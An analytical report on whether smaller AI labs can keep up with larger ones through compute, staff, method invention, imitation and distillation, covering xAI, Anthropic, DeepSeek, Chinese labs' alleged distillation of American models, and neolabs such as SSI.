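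Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so xAI may have made up for weaker methods with more compute. The regression by Mertens and colleagues is weak evidence against this.

SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) explains that the merger gave xAI access to SpaceX's capital. The merger also came with staff turnover, and Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that one investor group wanted SpaceX to analyse whether the departures had reduced xAI's value.

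In May, the company rented Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, which Musk had called "evil" three months earlier. According to the prospectus, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the contract runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. The fee is reduced for the first two months.

The full fee of $15 billion a year is nearly five times the AI division's revenue in 2025. SpaceX would presumably have kept the chips if it had expected its own researchers to gain more than that from them. The deal suggests that compute was worth more to Anthropic than to xAI, which would make sense if compute is more useful to a lab with more researchers and xAI was short of researchers. SpaceX may have had other motives. Analysts told Fortune (2026) that it wanted a major AI customer to show investors before its listing, and it was already training Grok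 5 on Colossus 2.

xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, improved after giving up those chips. In July, it released Grok 4.5, which Musk rated as roughly comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Is Closing In On Anthropic's AI Capabilities*. In August, Grok 4.6 scored essentially the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index and just below Claude Fable 5. The Epoch Capabilities Index was less favourable and put the lab nearly eight months behind the trend.

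SpaceX had also agreed to buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers, for $60 billion. The Tech Capital reported that Cursor had described itself as "bottlenecked by compute" when it began training its models on Colossus. SpaceX had spare chips to offer, and Cursor had a product and a team. The purchase may explain some of Grok's later progress, but Grok 4.5 and 4.6 came so soon after the partnership that its effect on them is unclear.

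### Anthropic's rise

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It began as a small lab, but it had a lot of compute well before it took the lead. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and investors valued it at more than $18 billion by early 2024. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it had about 210,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, a little over half of OpenAI's total, and about two-thirds of OpenAI's total a year later.

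Anthropic set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. By then it had probably narrowed the gap in compute further, and its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion in May. Anthropic's case shows that a lab can overtake somewhat larger rivals, but its disadvantage was far smaller than the tenfold one that a typical small lab faces.

Anthropic could grow so quickly because larger companies supported it. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Epoch AI has since identified nearly that much debt behind the expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy TPUs for Anthropic to lease, and about $15.2 billion to build five data centres. The chip company Broadcom agreed to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt, and Google gave similar support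 for the data centres. Most of the debt that Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest. Investors wanted 8.5% for the rest of the TPU debt, which is also repaid last. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more later.

Anthropic was short of compute in the spring of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes paying customers who ran into usage limits and outages, and a source told Axios that the company scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was wary of ordering too much compute because a fall in demand could then bankrupt the company. Anthropic took the lead a few months later, so a lab can lead with less compute than it wants.

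Focus is the usual explanation for Anthropic's success. The company concentrated on businesses and programmers, and its programming tool Claude Code became a major hit, while OpenAI pursued a mass market with ChatGPT. Serving fewer free users leaves more compute for research, and Anthropic probably did use a larger share of its compute for R&D than OpenAI in 2025. But the difference was too small to make up for OpenAI's larger total. Claude Code's popularity is also partly a result of Anthropic's good models, so it can't by itself explain how Anthropic made them.

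### DeepSeek and the cost of V3

DeepSeek is the most famous example of a small lab that came close to the frontier. Its DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from six months earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at only $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and calculated the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 for each of the 2.788 million chip-hours.

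Willison pointed out that Meta had used 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and V3 seemed to be the stronger model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats the comparison as evidence that better algorithms can improve models even without more compute. Those it names include a mixture-of-experts design and a more compact form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate different parts of a text.

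Epoch AI finds the widely doubted $5.6 million figure plausible, because DeepSeek's chips could have done the necessary 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the stated time at only 23% of their peak speed.

According to the technical report, the figure covers only V3's official training. It excludes earlier research, the experiments DeepSeek used to choose its algorithms and data, salaries, and other overheads. If final runs took the same share of research compute spending at DeepSeek as Denain and Wu found at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek spent about $25–45 million on research compute for a final run of this size.

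DeepSeek may have had many more chips than that implies. One analyst claimed in November 2024 that it had more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. Renting 50,000 for a year at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $880 million. The claim was never confirmed, and some of the chips would have served customers. Even if all 50,000 were as fast as an H100, they would have amounted to only about an eighth of OpenAI's compute at the time.

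In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it made by giving V3 further training with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated the compute for the main part of this training by multiplying the number of training steps, the questions per step, the attempts per question, the tokens per attempt, the parameters in use and the operations per parameter for each token:

$$8{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 64 \times 4{,}000 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times 8 \approx 6 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

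The number of questions and attempts comes from DeepSeek's earlier work, so the extra training compute could easily be half the estimate. Adding the estimate to V3's training compute gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1. The extra training cost roughly $1 million.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained o1 with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as DeepSeek used for its model. This estimate is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and used little compute for the later stages of training, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. The two models performed similarly, with o1 scoring higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek published both scores.

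R1 was also about 27 times cheaper for customers per token of output, which made it look even more efficient than it was. Epoch AI attributes most of the price difference to OpenAI's large profit margins, and guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in the efficiency of its methods.

Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* credits R1 to a relatively small team. DeepSeek's chief executive still considered compute important, though many took R1 as proof that talent matters more. He said that the company's problem was restrictions on the supply of advanced chips and that money had never been an issue. DeepSeek's success is strong evidence that a small lab can follow the leaders closely, but weaker evidence that it could have led, because OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked.

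### Startups that left the race

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are famous because they succeeded. Other startups with well-known founders and large budgets set out to build frontier models at about the same time, but soon gave up or sold most of what they had.

Adept, which Luan co-founded in 2022, raised about $420 million, according to the chapter list of *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. It wanted to build AI that could use any computer program. In January 2024, it released Fuyu-Heavy, which it called the third most capable model for text and images together. The two ahead of it, from OpenAI and Google, were 10 to 20 times larger. Luan said soon afterwards that companies selling only general models would struggle against Meta's free ones and the "ridiculous amounts of compute" that the biggest companies were using. He hoped to avoid competing with them directly by focusing on agents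 for business customers. Amazon hired him and much of his team in June 2024.

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to co-found Character.AI, which trained its own models for conversation. Google rehired him in August 2024 in a deal that also gave it a licence to the startup's technology.

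DeepMind was also a startup until Google bought it in 2014. Of the eight startups in these histories, only OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are still independent labs working near the frontier. The other five joined larger companies or lost their leading researchers to them. The true proportion of failures is probably higher, because startups that failed early or raised little money attracted less attention.

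Luan's explanation, Cursor's complaint about compute and xAI's need for capital all suggest that the cost of chips is a major reason small labs struggle to stay independent. Large companies were also paying huge sums for talent, and founders may have left because the offers were good.

### Staying small in compute or staff

The table compares four labs that began as startups, each with a larger rival at the time. The figures for Anthropic and SpaceXAI are from late 2025, before the models in the last column.

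| Lab | Staff | Compute | Position reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | 3% of Google's AI specialists | Far below Google's total | First |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Relatively small | Perhaps an eighth of OpenAI's | About six months behind in efficiency |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A third of DeepMind's | Two-thirds of OpenAI's | First |
| SpaceXAI, August 2026 | At most a third of DeepMind's | About a third of OpenAI's | Nearly eight months behind the trend |

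OpenAI reached the frontier with a small staff, and Anthropic reached it with a large staff that was still much smaller than DeepMind's. Neither clearly did so with little compute. OpenAI had much less compute than Google as a whole, but it may have had more for its main project than any single team at Google could get. Among labs with around a tenth of the leaders' compute, DeepSeek came close to the frontier in early 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about seven months behind the trend in September 2026.

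Successful labs have not stayed small for long. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its staff grew from a few hundred to roughly 4,500 by July 2026, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI*. Some of the new employees serve customers, but no team of 150 specialists has led the field since 2023, and it is unclear whether one still could.

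Compute per employee varies widely among labs. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 520 H100-equivalents per employee and DeepMind had about 240. SpaceXAI had at least 270, and possibly far more, because the available count gives only an upper limit on its staff. Anthropic's higher ratio and better models fit the idea that a lab gains more from extra chips than from extra people. But the staff counts include people who do no research, and Anthropic's success had already helped it pay for the chips.

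## How much smaller labs gain by copying larger ones

Most small labs that come close to the frontier do so after a larger lab has shown what works. They can read the larger lab's papers, hire its staff and train on its models' output. A small lab that improves as fast as the leaders might improve much more slowly without them, so its speed is weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

### How far behind the followers are

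Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Anthropic's $4.1 billion of R&D compute was about 19 times what Z.ai spent in a year and 29 times what MiniMax spent, though the accounts cover slightly different periods.

Some Chinese labs may have more chips than outsiders can count. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the mismatch is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

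*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in capability by an average of four months since January 2026. An October 2025 analysis had put the average at three months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time was American.

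These figures depend on how one measures the lag. Labs release models every few months, so the frontier moves in jumps, as the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 more than eight months earlier, so the lag was somewhere in between. Edwards and Emberson measured an average gap of 8 points. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, that is nearly seven months of progress, so their four-month figure may be low.

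Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, came out about five months after the trend line passed its score. By mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised the record to 166, almost 9 points above K3's score.

The lag is similar for hacking ability, which governments watch particularly closely. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different set of tests.

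Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In Epoch AI's index, by contrast, no Chinese model has led. The two indexes differ less on the size of the gap, because a lead of a few per cent can still take months to close.

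### Inventing methods faster

Epoch AI examined three ways for a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up. The lab could invent better methods faster than the leaders do, reproduce their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Only inventing better methods offers much hope of overtaking the leaders directly.

Moonshot claims success with its own inventions. According to 李's *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (2026), the company said that design changes made K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, its model from July 2025. It also said that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as it otherwise would from 40 trillion.

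If both claims are right and the gains multiply, Moonshot's methods became five times as efficient in a year. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the field's methods improved about threefold a year. Moonshot's efficiency would then have grown about 1.7 times as much as its rivals', which is impressive but would close only part of a tenfold gap.

Moonshot may not keep that advantage for long, because it publishes its core techniques, and OpenAI and Google can test them in larger training runs than Moonshot can afford. Some methods also work better at scale, so large labs may benefit more from invention overall.

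### Reproducing the leaders' methods

A lab can sometimes reconstruct a breakthrough from very little information. A small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, but built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

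Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Several labs produced their own within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to do so. Once a lab knows that an idea works, it can commit researchers and chips to it with less fear of failure. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before it announced the model, so its rivals were further behind than the release dates suggest.

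A follower that understood every new method on the day a model came out would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the frontier rises by about 3.5 points in that time. Followers also have to find out what methods work, which helps explain why MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs.

Large labs benefit from spillovers too. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, a French lab, but many others have moved from universities to the richest labs.

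Epoch AI cites a finding from other industries that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2–3%. If that relationship held for a tenfold increase, the firm's value would rise by a factor of 1.6–2. Market value is a poor measure of AI progress, and a tenfold increase is far larger than ordinary changes in spending. Still, this rough estimate gives little reason to think that spillovers from other labs' research could alone make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

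### Training on the leaders' outputs

Distillation is the form of copying that most clearly favours followers, since a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. In its original form, a student model learns from both a teacher model's answers and the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't reveal all these probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the text the models produce.

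The results for DeepSeek's R1 show how the benefit varies with the size of the student model. The students are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, tested on mathematics (AIME and MATH) and science (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
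| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. A lab can therefore save far more compute through distillation if it wants a model for school mathematics than if it wants one with broad knowledge.

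Two other cases are better evidence about general ability. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with roughly a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in compute.

OpenAI distils its own models into cheaper "mini" versions, which may have several times fewer parameters. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. GPT-5 mini scored 145.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scored 150, a gap of about four months of progress. The mini models do worst on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

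Distillation doesn't take much data. The smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion in total. But a smaller lab that wants a strong reasoning model probably also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires practice environments and a lot of compute. Answers from another lab's model can't fully replace either.

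### A tenfold gap and a severalfold saving

If distillation cuts a follower's compute needs by a factor *s*, a tenfold gap shrinks to 10/*s*. Some rough assumptions turn this into months. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year, everyone's methods become three times as efficient each year, and both sides have equally good methods at any given time. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, then grows twelvefold a year. The follower's lag in years is

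$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln(10/s)}{\ln 12}$$

| Saving from distillation | Compute gap left | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10x | 11 months |
| 2x | 5x | 8 months |
| 3x | 3.3x | 6 months |
| 5x | 2x | 3 months |
| 10x | None | None |

The last row is unrealistic because a follower has to wait for the leader to release a model before learning from it. A four-month lag corresponds to a saving of 4.4x, and a seven-month lag to 2.3x. This fits Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold gain.

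The match is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the savings directly. If the true gap is twentyfold, as the R&D spending of Anthropic and Z.ai suggests, the same lags imply savings twice as large. Anything else that helps followers more than leaders would also count as distillation in this calculation.

A comparison of two real models gives a similar result. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points lower. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-5's at 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. General improvement in methods over those months would explain a factor of 1.7. Distillation, Moonshot's own inventions and the slightly lower score would explain the remaining factor of nearly 7. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so the real factor could be quite different.

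### The accusations against Chinese labs

American labs have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. In February 2026, OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, as Liu reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, and said the company redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

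The numbers later grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven Chinese labs and gave recent counts for five of them.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
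| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, a figure Epoch AI uses for MiniMax, Alibaba collected about 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly 400 times as much text as the models distilled from R1 were trained on. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training.

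Moonshot has denied that K3 came from distillation. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said in July that the improvement came from the company's original work on the model's design. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for such accusations. Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which was also accused, said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder", according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). He called distillation a common technique across the industry.

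Anthropic has an interest in the dispute because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and competes with these labs for customers. It also has not published the account records behind its claims. But its counts are detailed, and OpenAI and the US government have made similar accusations, so several of these labs probably did train on American models' outputs. How much they gained is far less certain, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't quantify it. Anthropic wrote in February that the labs' advances depended "in significant part" on its own and other American models. In September it added that its experiments had produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, but it gave no estimate of the compute saved.

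K3 shows how hard it is to tell how much a smaller lab has gained by copying. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. A researcher also found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. But Anthropic had released Fable only the month before K3 came out, which left Moonshot little time to use it. Anthropic's September report describes only one lab, Z.ai, as trying to distil Fable.

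OpenAI later linked Moonshot to a campaign against OpenAI's models that began on July 1. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 suspicious requests on July 24 and 25. K3 had been released on July 16, so data collected on those two days could only have helped later models. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who publicly attacked K3, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

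The labs' scores also don't follow the amount of data they collected. In the February figures, MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but by September Moonshot's best model was 9.5 points ahead of MiniMax's. Two labs are a tiny sample, and Anthropic may have missed some campaigns, but Moonshot clearly had other strengths.

### Explaining a steady lag

Smaller labs might trail the leaders by a steady interval because scale gives a real advantage or because copying is easy. Labs with a tenth of the compute might reach each level of capability on their own a fixed time after the leaders, or they might reproduce each new model a few months after its release.

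If the leaders stopped improving, only followers with their own source of progress would eventually overtake the leaders' last models. Real followers probably combine imitation with progress of their own. Today's labs are too close together in capability to be sharing nothing, but pure imitators would not need all the experiments that MiniMax and Z.ai run.

If a small lab took the lead, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't only copying larger ones. The closest example so far is K3, which at its release ranked first in Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of models for programming websites. It was the first open-weight model to beat the closed ones there. But programming websites is a narrow skill, and a lab could also reach first place by combining the strengths of several models it copies. No lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute has led a broad index such as Epoch AI's.

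A change in the compute gap would be another test. Epoch AI guesses that the compute gap between American and Chinese labs has stayed about the same, and that this is why the lag has too. It expects the gap to grow as American companies build huge data centres and export controls hold Chinese companies back. If the leaders' compute grew fourfold a year and the followers' grew threefold, the formula above implies that the lag would lengthen by about 1.4 months a year. Because capabilities jump with each release, it would take several years to notice this change.

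ByteDance is close to a natural experiment on distillation, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The company is not among the seven labs that Anthropic accused of distillation. Epoch AI suspects that ByteDance's Doubao Pro was inefficient for its size, which would fit with rivals saving compute through distillation. But ByteDance is much richer than Moonshot or Z.ai and has less need to economise, which could also explain the inefficiency.

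The most direct test is whether followers keep up when they lose access to the best models. Anthropic has kept its Mythos models from the general public since the first, Mythos Preview, appeared in April 2026, and by September it had seen no attempts to distil them. Yet it warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Z.ai had therefore come close to a withheld model within about six months, though not necessarily on its own. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai had collected answers to hacking problems from another American lab's top model, which was still available.

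Blocking distillation at one lab has the same weakness. Anthropic estimates that its newer safeguards cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that the two companies then turned to GPT-6 Astra, though that claim rests largely on anonymous sources. A fair test would need every leading lab to block distillers at the same time. If the followers' lag then grew from one release to the next, distillation had contributed much of their ability to keep up.

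## What researchers and forecasters expect of the new research startups

Unlike most followers, neolabs hope to get ahead with new methods. But several of the best-funded have released no models, so any judgment of their prospects has to rely partly on expert opinion. The founders know their methods best but also have to impress investors, while outside forecasters have less at stake and know less about the methods.

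### Sutskever's case for a small lab

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the neural network boom in 2012, and later co-founded OpenAI. He left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he thought SSI could compete, in an interview titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

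Sutskever calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many different ideas. Labs then spent about five years scaling up pre-training, because buying more chips and data was a low-risk way to get a better model. They all ended up doing much the same thing, and he thinks there are now "more companies than ideas". He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, so he expects a shortage of ideas to limit progress again.

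In the 1990s, he says, researchers had good ideas but their computers were too slow to demonstrate them convincingly, a problem labs no longer have. AlexNet used two chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates to about two of today's. Barnett's catalogue of innovations supports his point, though it leaves out the compute used on ideas that failed.

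He also argues that the large labs have a smaller advantage in research than their budgets would suggest. They spend much of their money on inference, and a lab with products needs engineers and salespeople. Its researchers spend time on product features and divide the remaining compute among many projects. SSI has no customers, so it can concentrate on its own line of research.

Sutskever accepts that more compute helps a lab build the best system, especially when every lab uses the same approach. His case therefore depends on SSI having a different approach. He says that today's models generalise much worse than people, who can learn a new skill from far less data. He also says that SSI is investigating ideas for fixing this, but he wouldn't describe these ideas, so outsiders can't judge them.

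Patel objected that the Transformer became standard only after researchers had tested it with more and more compute. If SSI had 50 ideas, how would it know which was the next Transformer? If a $1 million test could identify the good one, SSI could try all 50 for $50 million. If a reliable test cost $100 million, trying them all would cost $5 billion, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others, but gave no figures.

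Even if he is right about the ideas, SSI might not stay ahead for long. He expects that once one lab succeeds with a new approach, the others will know that something different is possible and try to work out how it was done.

### Research compute at a large and a small lab

Patel also cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. The table uses OpenAI's 2025 figures to check Sutskever's argument. The calculations are based on three assumptions: half of OpenAI's compute went to R&D, final training runs took the same 9.6% of R&D compute spending as in 2024, and SSI spent its $3 billion entirely on research compute over three years.

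| Compute spending per year | OpenAI | SSI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $16.7 billion | $1 billion | 17 |
| Without inference | $8.3 billion | $1 billion | 8 |
| Without inference and final training runs | $7.5 billion | $1 billion | 7.5 |

OpenAI still has several times as much research compute as SSI, though Sutskever is right that the gap is much smaller than the gap in total compute. If half of OpenAI's experiments only served product features, it would have nearly four times SSI's compute for everything else. It would have to divide that equally among four projects before SSI could match any one of them. OpenAI could also move its chips to a single project if an idea looked good enough, as it did when it overtook Google.

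The assumption of $1 billion a year is probably too generous to SSI. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment that would help increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to do this within 12 months. The companies did not disclose the amount, but Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture*.

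If SSI spends $5 billion over two years, or $2.5 billion a year, and that buys ten times the compute it had before, the earlier compute would have cost about $250 million a year at the same prices. Even if SSI could spend all $8 billion it has ever raised over those two years, that estimate would rise only to $400 million a year. On these estimates, OpenAI would have had roughly 20 to 30 times as much experiment compute as SSI in 2025. Newer chips do more for each dollar, so the true ratio may have been somewhat lower.

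Sutskever said at the time of the deal that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". This is consistent with his claim that a lab can develop an idea with modest compute, and with Patel's objection that someone has to test the idea at a larger scale. If OpenAI's compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, as it did in 2025, a tenfold increase in SSI's compute over one year would cut its disadvantage by about half.

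Reflection AI, a neolab that develops open-weight models, agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for capacity at Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). It also signed a contract worth more than $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius for the same period, according to The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026). Together, the two deals cost about $2.1 billion a year. If OpenAI again uses half of its planned $50 billion in compute spending for R&D, it will spend about 12 times as much on R&D compute as Reflection will pay for both deals in a year.

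### What researchers say limits their work

The value of extra compute depends on whether a shortage of chips or of people is slowing research. In interviews in March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, with every copy as skilled as the original and able to think 30 times faster. The company would have 900 times as much research labour. Its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate, and it would have extra compute to run the copies.

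The researchers each chose a past project that had taken at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone. They then estimated how long the company would need to make 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress, though some preferred other periods. The table shows their answers as speed-ups.

| Researcher | One past project | 3–5 years of progress | 10 years of progress or more |
|---|---|---|---|
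| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x | 2–3x |
| 2 | 2–10x | 3.3x | No estimate |
| 3 | 8–11x, possibly much more | No estimate | 20x |
| 4 | 10x | 10x | 2.5–3.3x |
| 5 | No estimate | 3x | 5–10x |

All these speed-ups are tiny compared with a 900-fold increase in labour. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments. One said that their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

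The answers allow a rough estimate of how much faster a lab with ten times the staff might progress. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, a 1.5x speed-up from 900 times the labour implies a 1.1x speed-up from ten times the labour. A 20x speed-up from 900 times the labour implies 2.8x. Both estimates are probably too low for a real lab, because the first extra researchers should help more than later ones, who have to share the same chips.

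The researchers disagreed about how well people can work around a compute shortage. One thought running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would make the work ten times faster, while another expected a gain of only 5%. One researcher said training with human feedback worked for GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2, so a startup that tested it only on small models might have wrongly rejected it.

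Some comments support small teams. One researcher said that development in real organisations "slows down the more engineers you add". Another thought that fixing poor communication and wasteful projects in large companies could make research much more efficient, but suspected that most progress came from exceptional experiments that would happen anyway. Sutskever also expects diminishing returns from adding similar people. He told Patel he didn't know how much a lab would gain from copies of himself, because it needs people who think differently from one another.

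Forethought questioned only five researchers, whom it found through its own professional contacts, and it thinks they best represent those who expect fairly rapid progress. It asked only about extra labour, so the answers do not directly show how much faster a lab would progress with ten times the chips. The researchers said small experiments often took longer to code than to run. AI coding tools have improved greatly since 2024, so a shortage of chips probably limits even small experiments more now than it did then.

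### What the neolabs have and what they have released

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* compares six heavily funded startups. Besides SSI and Reflection AI, they are Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati; Ineffable Intelligence, led by David Silver, who ran reinforcement learning research at DeepMind; AMI Labs, led by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun; and Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean founded after leaving Google. The scores in the table are from version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026, when the top five models scored between 54 and 58.

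| Lab | Founded | Money raised | Compute | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | June 2024 | About $8 billion | Nvidia's next-generation chips | No model |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | About $2.1 billion a year in rent | 30 |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Over $2 billion | At least 1 gigawatt, starting in 2027 | 26 |
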